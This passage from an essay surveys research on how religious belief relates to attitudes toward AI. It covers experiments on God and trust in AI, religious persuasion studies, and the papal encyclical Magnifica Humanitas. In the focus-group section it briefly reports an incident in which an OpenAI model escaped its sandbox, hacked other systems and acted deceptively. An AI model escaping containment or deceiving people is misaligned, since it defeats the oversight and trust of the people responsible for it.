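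Experiments could provide the causal evidence these surveys lack. Researchers can't randomly assign people to a religion, but they can randomly remind some of them of God. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight preregistered experiments of this kind, with 2,462 people in total. Participants thinking about God were more willing to consider AI recommendations on subjects from films and food to mutual funds and dental procedures.

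In one experiment described by Duke University's Fuqua School of Business in *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, researchers asked people to write about what God meant to them. In another, they played either religious or secular music in a dental clinic's waiting room. Keisha Cutright, who teaches marketing at the school, said people still tended to prefer human advice, but that a reminder of God brought the preference "closer to 50/50 in many situations".

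Karataş and Cutright proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes. As a result, they suggested, people lose confidence in human advice and become more open to AI. They also tested whether people accept AI because it seems mysterious, as God does, and found no support for that idea.

Other researchers then repeated five of the eight experiments, following the original procedures closely, and found no clear effect in any of them (Moore, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024, *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*). The entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* in FORRT's public atlas of replications gives correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for the first four. A correlation of 0.03 is tiny. If half the people in a comparison group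 accepted an AI's recommendation, about 53% of those reminded of God would.

The replications covered only the experiments originally run online, not the other three, which presumably include the one in the dental clinic. Moore and colleagues could not explain why the original results did not replicate. They concluded that the evidence was "less compelling than the original paper purported".

In *Reply to Moore et al* (2024), the original researchers, Karataş and Cutright, argued that the effect depends on whether participants do what the experimenters ask ("manipulation adherence") and on their existing attitudes to AI. Either could matter in principle. Participants who type a few careless words about God may not think about God at all, and those who already like AI have less room to become more accepting of it.

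Neither explanation would support the original claim as stated. If researchers exclude people who ignored the writing task, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable, because people who write carefully about God may differ from those who write carefully about something else. If the effect appears only among people with certain attitudes to AI, it is narrower than the 2023 paper suggested. A new experiment could test both explanations if researchers measured attitudes to AI before assigning people to groups and decided in advance whose answers to exclude.

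Evidence from Japan casts further doubt on the proposed chain of thought. *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences* describes two studies, with 168 and 120 people, in which participants wrote about either God or daily activities. Those who wrote about God felt smaller, as Karataş and Cutright would expect, but they did not see humans as more imperfect, and their choices about AI-generated art and investments did not change. With such small samples, the studies could have missed a modest effect, but feeling small does not seem to lead automatically to trusting machines.

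Karataş and Cutright also found support for their theory in data on the use of robo-advisers, programs that give financial advice, among 53,563 people in 21 countries. The failed replications did not test this result. But it is a correlation in survey data, and religious people may differ from others in wealth, access to a human adviser and many other things that affect how they invest. Until someone reproduces the experiments, campaigners should not assume that mentioning God will raise or lower an audience's trust in AI.

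### Whether AI weakens religion

AI may also affect religious belief. Jackson and colleagues investigated whether robots and AI make people less religious. They argue that people often turn to God for help with practical problems, such as illness or hardship, and may do so less if machines seem able to solve them.

Researchers compared 68 countries between 2006 and 2019. In countries with many industrial robots, the share of people who called religion important in their daily lives fell by about 3% per decade, while in countries with few robots it barely changed. The difference remained after they accounted for wealth, population, mobile phones and access to electricity. The pattern was similar across 110 American metropolitan areas.

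Countries can differ in ways that statistical controls miss, so the researchers also followed individuals. They used a New Zealand survey that ran from 2009 to 2020, in which 69,021 people took part at least once. People whose jobs involved more AI had much lower odds of believing in God. But when the researchers looked for changes within the same person, among those who had taken part at least six times, the odds of belief were only about 2% lower when the person's job involved more AI.

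The researchers estimated exposure to AI from how important programming was to a person's occupation. Most programmers in 2009 did not work on AI, and the survey ended two years before ChatGPT appeared, so the results may apply more to programmers than to people who talk to chatbots.

A study at an Indonesian factory measured employees' exposure to AI directly as the company introduced it. Among 238 workers, most of them Muslim, those who worked more with AI later reported that religion had been less important to them over the previous week. The link held after the researchers accounted for how religious the workers were at the start. But the study lasted only three weeks, which is too short to show that anyone lost their faith.

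In the final study, Jackson and colleagues randomly assigned 1,400 people to read about three advances in either AI or science, and asked how far each one strengthened or weakened their religious conviction. People who read about AI reported 0.71 points less conviction on the rating scale than those who read about science. The difference was 1.05 points among religious participants and only 0.19 among the nonreligious.

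This shows that articles about AI and science affect people's answers differently, but not that the AI articles weakened anyone's faith. There was no control group that read nothing or something unrelated, so part of the gap could come from the science articles strengthening faith. A believer who reads about the brain, for example, may admire God's handiwork. Participants also had to judge for themselves whether an article had changed their faith, which people may not do accurately.

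If working with AI does make some people less religious, that could explain part of the link between religiosity and dislike of AI. Suppose that 100 believers and 100 nonbelievers have identical views, with 50 people in each group keen on AI. Ten of the keen believers then lose their faith after working with AI. Now 40 of the 90 remaining believers are keen (44%), compared with 60 of the 110 nonbelievers (55%). Believers have become warier of AI as a group, although nobody's opinion of it has changed.

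Jackson and colleagues think that religion might survive as a source of moral guidance because people generally dislike machines making moral decisions. This is less certain given the finding that the most religious Americans are the most likely to ask chatbots for moral advice. However, Zheng and colleagues found some evidence that people use chatbots alongside other advisers. In their second study, the link between religious practice and asking chatbots was stronger among people with better access to other sources of advice. This pattern did not appear with their other measures of religiosity and interest, so it remains unclear whether chatbots will eventually replace pastors or friends as advisers.

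### Using AI, trusting it and fearing it

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they measured different things. Zheng and colleagues mainly measured how often people use chatbots for moral advice. Karataş and Cutright measured trust, or at least willingness to accept a recommendation. *God or the Machine?* measured anxiety and a sense of threat. The same churchgoer could ask a chatbot how to settle a family quarrel, doubt its answer and fear what the company that built it will do next.

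Trust also depends on the task. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, asked 187 people, including some clergy, to compare advice from GPT-4 with answers by the ethics columnist of the *New York Times*. They rated the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose. People who judge a written answer on its merits may react differently to a robot that claims a preacher's role. Barna found that many practicing Christians trust AI to help them grow spiritually, while most worry that it will misread scripture, which also suggests that trust varies with the purpose.

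The interviews in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) show both openness to AI for prayer and wariness of it. One participant expected to tell the AI things that were hard to share with other people, which she thought would make her prayers more honest. Another feared that debating with the AI might place it "between the user and God". A third worried that even small changes to the direction of someone's prayers could have "cult-like influences". These objections concern a person's relationship with God, and someone could hold them without believing that AI threatens humanity.

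Different beliefs can also affect different attitudes toward AI. A habit of seeking guidance gives people a reason to use a chatbot, but it has no bearing on whether the chatbot's makers can control a more powerful system. People who object to developers playing God may still find the finished product useful.

These influences can partly cancel out. Palm and colleagues found that people who have used tools like ChatGPT tend to worry less about AI. Suppose that in another invented survey, each extra point of religiosity goes with 0.3 points more chatbot use, and each point of use goes with 0.2 points less worry. The indirect effect of religiosity on worry through chatbot use is 0.3 × −0.2 = −0.06. If religiosity also adds 0.10 points of worry through beliefs about God and human nature, the total effect is only 0.04 points more worry.

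Some groups of believers may be more open to AI than others. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports that more religious AI researchers are more likely to think governments should encourage the development of AI that has subjective experiences, whereas religious members of the public lean towards restricting it. Religious AI researchers may have chosen the field because they already saw nothing wrong with it, or their work may have changed their views.

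None of these studies shows whether religious belief makes people more afraid of catastrophic AI risk. Researchers could learn much more by asking the same people how often they use chatbots, how far they trust the answers and how likely they think it is that humans will lose control of AI.

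## How far religious messages change opinions

Campaigners want to know whether warnings in religious terms would change what believers think of AI. Dozens of experiments on religious messages about other political subjects give little support to the idea that such messages are especially persuasive. Researchers have tested which AI warnings people find compelling, but no published experiment seems to have compared religious with secular wording.

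### How a message changes an answer

The expectancy-value model's weighted average has this formula:

A = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

A is the attitude the person reports. Each v is the score of one consideration, from −1 (strongly against the proposal) to +1 (strongly for it), and each w is the weight of that consideration. A message can add a new consideration, with its own v and w, or change the weight of an existing one.

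Suppose a pollster asks a churchgoer whether companies should need government approval before releasing a powerful AI system. Three considerations come to her mind.

| Consideration | Score (v) | Weight (w) |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies won't police themselves | +1 | 2 |
| Approval would delay new medicines | −1 | 1 |
| China would go ahead anyway | −1 | 1 |

Her answer is (2 − 1 − 1)/4 = 0, the midpoint of the scale. She then reads that people are responsible for the power they create. If this thought has a score of +1 and a weight of 1, her answer becomes 1/5, or 0.2. On a scale from 0 to 100, she has moved from 50 to 60. A religious version, in which people must answer to God for the power they create, might carry a weight of 1.5, which would make her answer 1.5/5.5, or 0.27, about 64 on the same scale. The religious message moves her 14 points in total, but 10 of them come from an argument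 that a secular speaker could have made.

Real effects are likely to be much smaller. If the churchgoer had thought about AI a lot, and her existing considerations had a total weight of 20 instead of 4, the secular message would move her by only 2.4 points. She might also forget the new thought before she answers. If only one in four people like her remembered it, a 10-point effect would average only 2.5 points. The message would not move someone who already had the thought in mind at full weight.

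The model describes how a religious message could be more persuasive than a secular one, but it doesn't show whether religious messages are in fact more persuasive. Researchers can't observe the weights directly, so they could choose weights to fit almost any result.

### Three averages of about one point

Sarkar and Coppock collected 58 treatment-outcome pairs from 43 studies in 26 papers. Each pair consists of one religious message and one opinion it was meant to change. The topics included immigration, climate change, women's political leadership and Covid-19, but not AI. Every study randomly assigned people to a religious message or to a comparison group without one.

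They obtained the original data and analysed every study in the same way, putting all the answers on a scale from 0 to 100. On a yes-or-no question, an effect of 1 point means that one more person in 100 says yes. On a question with five options, it equals one person in 25 moving up by one option.

The table gives their results in points, with standard errors in brackets. The last two columns show how much larger the effect was among more religious people than among less religious people, and among members of the religious group the message addressed than among everyone else.

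| Comparison | Estimates | Average effect | Extra effect, more religious | Extra effect, group members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious message or none | 36 | 1.1 (0.8) | 0.8 (0.7) | 1.4 (2.2) |
| Religious or similar secular message | 14 | 0.9 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.0) | 0.4 (3.2) |
| Endorsement by a religious leader | 8 | 1.0 (1.3) | −2.7 (1.4) | 0.9 (2.5) |

All three averages round to 1 point with a standard error of 1 point, which Sarkar and Coppock call "an unlikely coincidence". None is statistically distinguishable from zero. The first average is consistent with anything from a slight backfire to a gain of nearly 3 points.

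A one-point effect could still matter to a campaign. If a million people heard a message and 1% of them changed their answer to a yes-or-no question, that would be 10,000 people. But judging by the second row, a campaigner could expect much the same effect from a secular message with the same argument.

Sarkar and Coppock looked 66 times for differences in how religious people and others respond to religious messages. They found a statistically significant difference only three times, about as often as chance alone would produce one. Scholars had good reasons to expect religious people to respond more. Religious people might give extra weight to arguments from their own tradition, and familiar teachings might bring many related beliefs to mind. They might also learn from a religious leader's endorsement what their group thinks, which would give them more reason than outsiders to follow it.

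These experiments provide stronger evidence about religiosity than about affiliation. The extra effect among more religious people is unlikely to exceed about 2 points. The extra effect among group members could be anywhere from −3 to 6 points, a wide range because many researchers recruited only members and so had nobody to compare them with. A message in evangelical language might work noticeably better on evangelicals than on others, but these experiments provide no good evidence that it does.

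### Why some messages did much better than others

Effects vary widely between studies. In the first comparison, Sarkar and Coppock estimate that true effects have a standard deviation of about 4 points (3.6 before rounding). If those effects follow a bell curve around the average of 1.1 points, about 95% of them lie between −6 and 8 points. Roughly one message in five would have an effect of more than 4 points, and more than a third would move opinion in the opposite direction from the one intended. These shares are rough because the standard deviation is uncertain.

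The individual estimates range even more widely, from −14 to 31 points, but the extremes are unreliable. The 31-point effect comes from Wallsten and Nteta (2016), who showed Americans a mock newspaper article in which clergy called for immigration reform. As Sarkar and Coppock report in their appendix, the version attributed to the United Methodist Church had only 50 participants. The same article had no measurable effect among 175 people when it named the Catholic Church. The Latter-day Saint version had 14 participants, far too few to show how Latter-day Saints respond to their leaders.

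Some large effects are better supported. Blair and colleagues (2021) found a 10-point effect in Nigeria from a recorded radio-style programme. In it, a well-known Muslim cleric quoted the Qur'an and asked listeners to accept repentant former members of the armed group Boko Haram. The comparison group heard a similar programme about hygiene. Chauchard and Badrinathan (2025) found an 11-point effect in India from a Hindu message against sectarianism, and Masoud, Jamal and Nugent (2016) found an 8-point effect in Egypt from a Qur'anic case for women's political leadership.

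Sarkar and Coppock say plainly that they do not know why some effects are large and others are not. They tested three possible explanations:

- Messages that resembled real religious communication did better than short, artificial ones, by 3.4 points (standard error 1.5).
- Messages about tolerance, for example of immigrants or former fighters, did better than others by 4.1 points (standard error 2.1), which was not quite statistically significant.
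- Messages that stressed their religious foundations did no better than the rest (−0.5 points, standard error 1.7).

The finding about realistic messages is the most useful to a preacher, but it is tentative. Sarkar and Coppock classified the messages after they had seen the results, and testing three explanations gives about a 14% chance of at least one false positive. The realistic messages may also have differed from the rest in other ways. The Nigerian programme, for example, was realistic, but it was also about forgiveness and came from a respected local cleric.

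Location could matter too. According to Sarkar and Coppock, 22 of the 43 studies tested Christian messages in the United States and 15 took place in sub-Saharan Africa. Five tested Muslim messages in the Middle East and North Africa, and one tested a Hindu message in India. None took place in Europe, South America or Oceania, and none tested a Jewish or Buddhist message. There are too few studies in most places to tell whether the Indian and Nigerian messages worked because of the country, the religion, the subject or the wording.

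### Why earlier reviews were more optimistic

Two earlier reviews, by Djupe and Smith (2019) and by McClendon (2019), concluded that religious messages often influence political attitudes and that the effect depends on the listener's religion. Sarkar and Coppock agree that some messages work and others don't, but disagree that the effect depends on the listener's religion. They offer two explanations for why their conclusion differs.

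Each earlier review covered more than 30 types of effect, including many that only one or two experiments had measured. Sarkar and Coppock studied nine, for which they could combine enough results to see whether a finding held up in other experiments.

The other is selective reporting. Researchers tend to publish the comparisons that look interesting, and reviewers then choose among those. In Sarkar and Coppock's analysis, 31% of the estimates had never appeared in the original papers. Each of the earlier reviews cited only 10 of the 43 studies, although some of the others did not yet exist. Someone who read only the abstracts of the 26 papers would also overestimate how well these messages work, since 64% of the abstracts include a claim that a religious message or endorsement worked.

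Even the 1-point average could be too high if studies with disappointing results never became public. Sarkar and Coppock found no clear evidence of this, but their test could not rule it out. When they adjusted for possible publication bias, the average effect of religious messages compared with no message fell to 0.3 points.

They also compared their results with 21 studies that they could not include. Ten supported their conclusions, two did not, and the rest were too different to judge. One of those two is Condra, Isaqzadeh and Linardi's (2019) experiment in Afghanistan, in which an actor asked people for charitable donations. The share who gave rose by 38 percentage points when he dressed as a cleric, but rose no further when he also quoted the Qur'an. Donating to a man in front of you is very different from changing your mind about a policy, so this is weak evidence about political sermons.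 But it suggests that religious leaders may affect behaviour in ways that opinion surveys do not capture.

Most of these experiments also exposed people only briefly to a single message, so they don't measure the effect of hearing the same theme for years, as a congregation may. Repeated sermons might have a larger effect than one short text, or they might add little because regular churchgoers have already heard the argument.

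### Which AI warnings people find compelling

Most tests of AI messages have measured which warnings people prefer rather than how far the messages change opinions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. It used three messages on each of six non-religious themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, including human extinction.

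The researchers used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they might call every message very convincing.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second-last in most groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms instead.

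The suggested explanations are that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The ranking doesn't test any of these. The first may apply differently to believers, since research suggests that people reminded of death cling more tightly to their existing worldview. A warning expressed in terms of that worldview might meet less resistance, but nobody has tested this for AI.

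A ranking also can't show whether a message changes anyone's mind. A worker who already thinks about AI and jobs every day may pick the jobs message as the most compelling because he agrees with it, even though it adds nothing to what he already thinks. The extinction message might seem far-fetched to him and still give him a new reason to support strict laws. Under the expectancy-value model, the message he ranks last could change his opinion more. Only a randomized experiment could show whether it does.

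The same limit applies to the statement by Pope Leo XIV that did best in Toscano and Stone's survey, where it appeared without his name. Many of the voters who agreed with it probably held that view already.

People may also find a message compelling without acting on it. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. But in focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs often saw retraining as their own responsibility and rarely connected the risk to politics. A jobs message could therefore rank first and still produce few signatures.

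### "Dehumanizing" and an AI that escaped

More recent focus groups suggest that people take catastrophe more seriously when they hear about a real incident. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script to show which lines they like.

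The July script argued that people should fear catastrophic AI risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox" (a closed test environment), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

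The firm also changed one complaint about present-day AI from "AI is making people dumber" to "AI is dehumanizing." The first had done poorly in July because people who used AI did not think it was making them dumber. The second scored much better in August, with slightly higher scores among liberals than conservatives.

"Dehumanizing" resembles a human-uniqueness message because it implies that people have something worth protecting from machines. But it doesn't mention God or the soul, and people may have understood it differently. For example, a Catholic might think of human dignity and an atheist of a call centre with no human staff. The word's success shows that some people like it, but not whether a religious version would do better.

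Engagious calls the effect of the Hugging Face story "sizable", but these focus groups had no control group, so they cannot show how much the new script changed anyone's opinion. Several other explanations are possible:

- The August participants may have been more worried about AI before they arrived.
- News about AI between the two rounds may have made everyone more receptive.
- Other changes to the script may have helped. In August it also admitted that AI risk can sound like science fiction, which may have disarmed sceptics.
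- People in a focus group hear one another's reactions, so one horrified participant can influence the rest.

Researchers could separate the effects of the three changes by testing every combination. Two versions of each passage would make eight scripts (2 × 2 × 2). Researchers would assign people to the scripts at random and have each person listen alone. A ninth group would hear nothing about AI.

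In July, participants in the focus groups supported the six proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe. So a pastor who wants a congregation to support safety rules may not need to convince anyone that extinction is likely.

A before-and-after survey at a Harvard University talk and discussion, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), has some of the same problems. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if nobody impedes its development, rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. The rise was almost certainly not due to sampling chance, but people who choose to attend such a talk may be unusually open to its argument, and some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

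The shift was smaller among people who already knew more about the subject. The expectancy-value model predicts this, since these people had more considerations in mind and heard fewer new ones. If the pattern holds elsewhere, religious messages about AI could change opinions more than those about immigration, on which most people made up their minds long ago. But this difference would shrink as AI becomes more familiar.

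### The missing experiment

Secular messages about AI can change opinions in randomized experiments. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, assigned 2,142 Americans to different accounts of AI's effect on the environment. A positive account made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology.

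No comparable experiment on religious warnings about AI appears to exist as of early December 2026. In one of the two nearest studies, Karataş and Cutright reminded people of God and measured whether they accepted an AI's advice. Moore and colleagues could not reproduce the effect. In the other, Jackson and colleagues tested whether reading about AI weakens religious conviction. Neither study presented participants with a religious argument for controlling AI.

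Climate research offers a partial model. In *Moral and Emotional Drivers of Climate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2026), researchers at the University of Turin registered a plan to compare three groups. One would read a religious narrative taken from papal speeches, another a purely informational message about the effects of climate change, and the third a neutral text.

An AI trial could use the same three groups, but its secular message should make a moral appeal, because a papal speech makes a moral appeal as well as a religious one. For example, one group could read that God has placed the earth in our care and another that we owe our children a safe world. Both messages would give the same facts about AI and make the same demand.

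Researchers should find out what participants value instead of guessing. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) compared climate messages matched to participants' actual top moral value with messages matched to the value researchers would presume from participants' politics. Campaigners could be making a similar presumption if they assume that all evangelicals care most about human uniqueness, or that all Catholics care most about dignity.

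### How many people a trial would need

A trial needs enough people to distinguish a real effect from chance. Suppose 50% of the comparison group support strict limits on AI. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), and accept a 5% risk of a false positive when there is none. For a two-sided test, which looks for effects in either direction, these choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96. The number of people needed in each group, or arm, is then approximately

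n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / d² = 3.92 / d²

Here d is the effect as a proportion, so 1 percentage point is 0.01. Each 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when half the people say yes (0.5 × 0.5). Researchers need 3.92/0.0016 = 2,450 people per arm to detect a 4-point effect and 3.92/0.0001 = 39,200 to detect a 1-point effect. An effect one quarter as large requires 16 times as many people because the formula divides by d².

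Researchers need even more participants to find out whether a message works better on religious people. If half of the participants are religious, detecting a difference between the two groups' effects takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Each group's effect is estimated from half as many people, which doubles the variance of the estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their variances, which doubles the variance again.

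| Size to detect | People per arm | Total for two arms | Total to compare two equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 39,200 | 78,400 | 313,600 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 19,600 | 78,400 |
| 4 points | 2,450 | 4,900 | 19,600 |

Studies often need even more people, because the difference between groups is usually smaller than the average effect. If a message raised support by 4 points among religious people and by 2 points among everyone else, the average effect would be 3 points and the difference would be 2. Researchers would need about 8,700 people to detect the average effect and 78,400 to detect the difference.

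A trial with 2,450 people per arm would be large for this field, and it would almost certainly detect an effect as big as the 10 points found in Nigeria. But if religious wording adds only 1 point to a secular message, as Sarkar and Coppock's average suggests, the trial would have only about an 11% chance of detecting it. A null result from a trial of that size would therefore not prove that religious wording adds nothing.

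Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by asking for people's opinions before they read anything. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants completed a survey, read a packet of material about AI and then answered again. If the first and second answers correlate at 0.7, the required sample falls by about half (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), from 39,200 to about 20,000 people per arm. However, some people may stick to their first answer to appear consistent.

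Small religious groups are harder to study. Detecting a 4-point effect among American Muslims would take 4,900 Muslim respondents, and a random sample would need about 408,000 adults to include that many. Researchers would have to recruit through mosques and community organisations instead, and would tend to miss Muslims who have little contact with either.

A trial of real sermons would need more people than an online survey. Everyone in a church hears the same sermon, so researchers would have to assign whole churches at random, and they would need a larger sample because members of one church resemble each other. Suppose 50 people in each church answer the survey, and 5% of the variation in opinion lies between churches. The required sample then grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, from 2,450 to about 8,450 people per arm. Each arm would need about 170 churches whose pastors are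 willing to let researchers choose the sermon.

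## Who delivers the message: popes, pastors and evangelical leaders

Sarkar and Coppock combined experiments and found that an endorsement by a religious leader moved opinion by about 1 point on average. This small average could mean that leaders have little influence, or that they persuade some listeners and put off others.

### How a source cue works

Few churchgoers can check a claim about AI for themselves, so they have to judge whether the speaker knows the subject and is honest. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows how this judgment affects what they believe. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AI companies could lose control of their systems, then hears a speaker warn of this. The listener's new estimate is 0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b), where a is the chance that the speaker would give the warning if the danger were real, and b is the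 chance that the speaker would give it if the danger were not real.

| How the listener sees the speaker | a | b | Belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 90% | 30% | 56% |
| Denounces every new technology | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Invents scares and ignores real dangers | 30% | 60% | 18% |

The speakers use the same words, but the second has no effect on the listener and the third makes the listener less worried. A pope who had condemned every invention since the telephone would, like the second speaker, have no effect.

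Shared identity can matter even when the speaker is no expert. A Catholic who learns that the pope wants limits on AI also learns something about her church's position, and she may want to support it. If she also belongs to a political party that disagrees with the pope, she is what political scientists call cross-pressured. She can change her mind about the issue or decide that the pope should stick to religion.

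Backlash happens when listeners move away from a speaker's position because they see the speaker as on the other political side. Suppose a papal statement raises support for AI limits by 4 points among Catholic Democrats and lowers it by 2 points among an equal number of Catholic Republicans. The average effect would be a 1-point increase, which would look like a weak success even though the statement had made Catholics more divided.

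### The pope's encyclical on AI

The most prominent religious statement on AI so far is *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical. He signed it on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it on 25 May. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers.

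The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) calls an encyclical one of the highest forms of papal document. The Church expects Catholics to take its moral teaching seriously, but the pope leaves them room to disagree about policy. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV writes that Catholic social teaching is not "a repertoire of technical solutions" and that anything said about AI may soon be out of date. A Catholic legislator could therefore accept that every worker has dignity and still vote against a particular law on automation.

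The pope addresses the letter to Catholics, to other Christians and to "all men and women of goodwill". Much of it rests on reasons that a secular reader could accept, such as fairness to workers and the danger of concentrated power. His demands include the following:

- Governments should set up strong legal frameworks and independent oversight, and international bodies should help to write fair rules for platforms, data and algorithms.
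- Legislators should set age limits for digital services and hold the providers responsible for protecting children.
- Whoever introduces AI or automation into a workplace should take verifiable steps to protect jobs, retrain workers and give them a say.
- When algorithms influence credit, hiring or access to services, people should be able to understand the decisions and contest them.
- Developers should be open about their work and accept responsibility towards the communities it affects.
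- Armed forces should keep the decision to use lethal force under human control, and should be able to reconstruct how an AI system contributed to an attack.

He also says that calling for a slower pace in adopting AI is not opposition to progress.

Paragraph 107 is about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Leo XIV argues that giving machines better morals is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few". He wants the public to be able to debate the ethical frameworks that companies build into their systems. Otherwise, he warns, the companies' moral vision will become the "invisible infrastructure" of AI. The philosopher Steven Umbrello called this the document's most original contribution, according to the National Catholic Register's *'A Hopeful Document'* (2026).

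This objection differs from the usual worry about catastrophic AI risk. Many alignment researchers fear that nobody will be able to make a very capable system reliably follow any values, while the pope asks whose values it will follow if they succeed. Solving one problem would not solve the other, because a company could hold an exemplary public debate about values and then lose control of its system, or keep perfect control and impose its own views on everyone. Someone with either worry could still support independent oversight.

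### Extinction and loss of control in the encyclical

Leo XIV never mentions human extinction through AI, or an AI system that escapes human control, in the encyclical's 245 paragraphs. Several passages come close:

- He says that even the designers of AI have only a limited understanding of how it works, because they "cultivate" these systems more than they build them. He concludes that the world needs more research and moral reflection, and does not go on to say that the systems might become uncontrollable.
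- He wants to "disarm" AI and prevent technology "from dominating humanity". The surrounding text is about commercial and military competition and about monopolies.
- He writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed", but this is part of his reply to transhumanism and posthumanism.
- He mentions weapons that could destroy all of humanity, by which he means nuclear weapons.
- He warns that autonomous weapons make war easier to start and less subject to human control.

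He comes closest to discussing loss of control when he warns against institutions handing decisions on jobs, credit and public services entirely to automated systems, with nobody left to answer for the results. This resembles the passive loss of control in the Singapore Consensus, where people cede one decision after another. However, his concern is injustice to the people these systems reject, and he doesn't suggest that humanity could permanently lose the ability to take the decisions back.

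A priest who cited the encyclical as a warning about extinction would be going beyond the text. He could accurately cite it in support of legal oversight, human control of weapons and a slower pace, which people worried about extinction often want too. The pope also tells readers not to "fuel unfounded fears", a line that a sceptic could quote against the priest.

### An AI company at the launch

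Leo presented the encyclical himself, the first pope to do so, and shared the panel with Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Olah told the audience that ambition, competition and financial pressure influence the people who build AI. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* quotes him as asking for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

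Olah's point was about source cues. An AI company may warn about AI to advertise how powerful its products are, or offer reassurance to protect its sales. The pope doesn't sell AI, so listeners have less reason to suspect his motives. Rocco D'Ambrosio, a political philosopher at the Pontifical Gregorian University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people respond to Leo because economic interests have not corrupted him.

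Olah's presence put some of that independence at risk. In a remark quoted by the National Catholic Register, the writer Matthew Walther compared it to Leo XIII inviting the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller to hear him speak on the dignity of labour. Paolo Carozza, a Notre Dame law professor who serves on Meta's oversight board, said the partnership made him nervous because AI companies would love a religious seal of approval. Andrea Ciucci of the Pontifical Academy for Life replied that the Church needs to talk to the people responsible for the technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the passage about AI systems that "grow" uses the same language as Anthropic.

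An engineer who doubts that a pope understands neural networks might find the message more credible with Olah, who helps make them, beside him. Somebody who distrusts AI companies might find it less credible. No published survey seems to have measured how Olah's presence affected people's trust in the encyclical.

Much of the early enthusiasm came from outside the Church. *'Love My Woke Pope'* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes an Instagram account with more than 3 million followers that greeted the pope's call to "disarm" AI with "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)". Such praise spreads the message, but it could also persuade conservatives that the pope sides with their opponents. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that readers could easily take some of the document's lines about power as criticism of the White House. Anna Rowlands, a theologian who spoke at the launch, warned Americans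 against reducing the document to a drama between Leo and President Trump.

### Evangelical leaders and Southern Baptists

A year earlier, two evangelical leaders had warned much more explicitly about loss of control. In May 2025, the pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote an open letter to Trump, which Perrigo reported for *Time* in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. They supported AI tools that cure diseases but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They also suggested that Trump convene a council to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do.

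Moore and Rodriguez took care to show that they supported Trump. Rodriguez had spoken at his first inauguration, and Moore had served on the evangelical board of his first campaign. They told Trump that he was the world's leader "by Divine Providence", and that America had to win the AI race, though not "at any cost". A Republican reader could accept their warning without feeling disloyal. But saying that America had to win also weakened their demand, because a government that must stay ahead of China has a reason to build the machines they feared.

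The letter reached journalists through the Future of Life Institute, according to Perrigo. Knowing this, some readers might trust the letter less because they suspect campaigners recruited the pastors, while others might trust it more because people who study AI risk supported it. Neither the letter nor the press coverage shows whether the letter changed Trump's mind or that of any evangelical.

Southern Baptists took up the subject before either the letter or the encyclical. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a twelve-article statement of principles on AI, signed by dozens of evangelicals. In June 2023 delegates to the denomination's annual meeting passed a resolution on AI. They urged Christians to help shape the technology instead of merely reacting to it, and called on government and industry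 leaders to develop and regulate it with great care.

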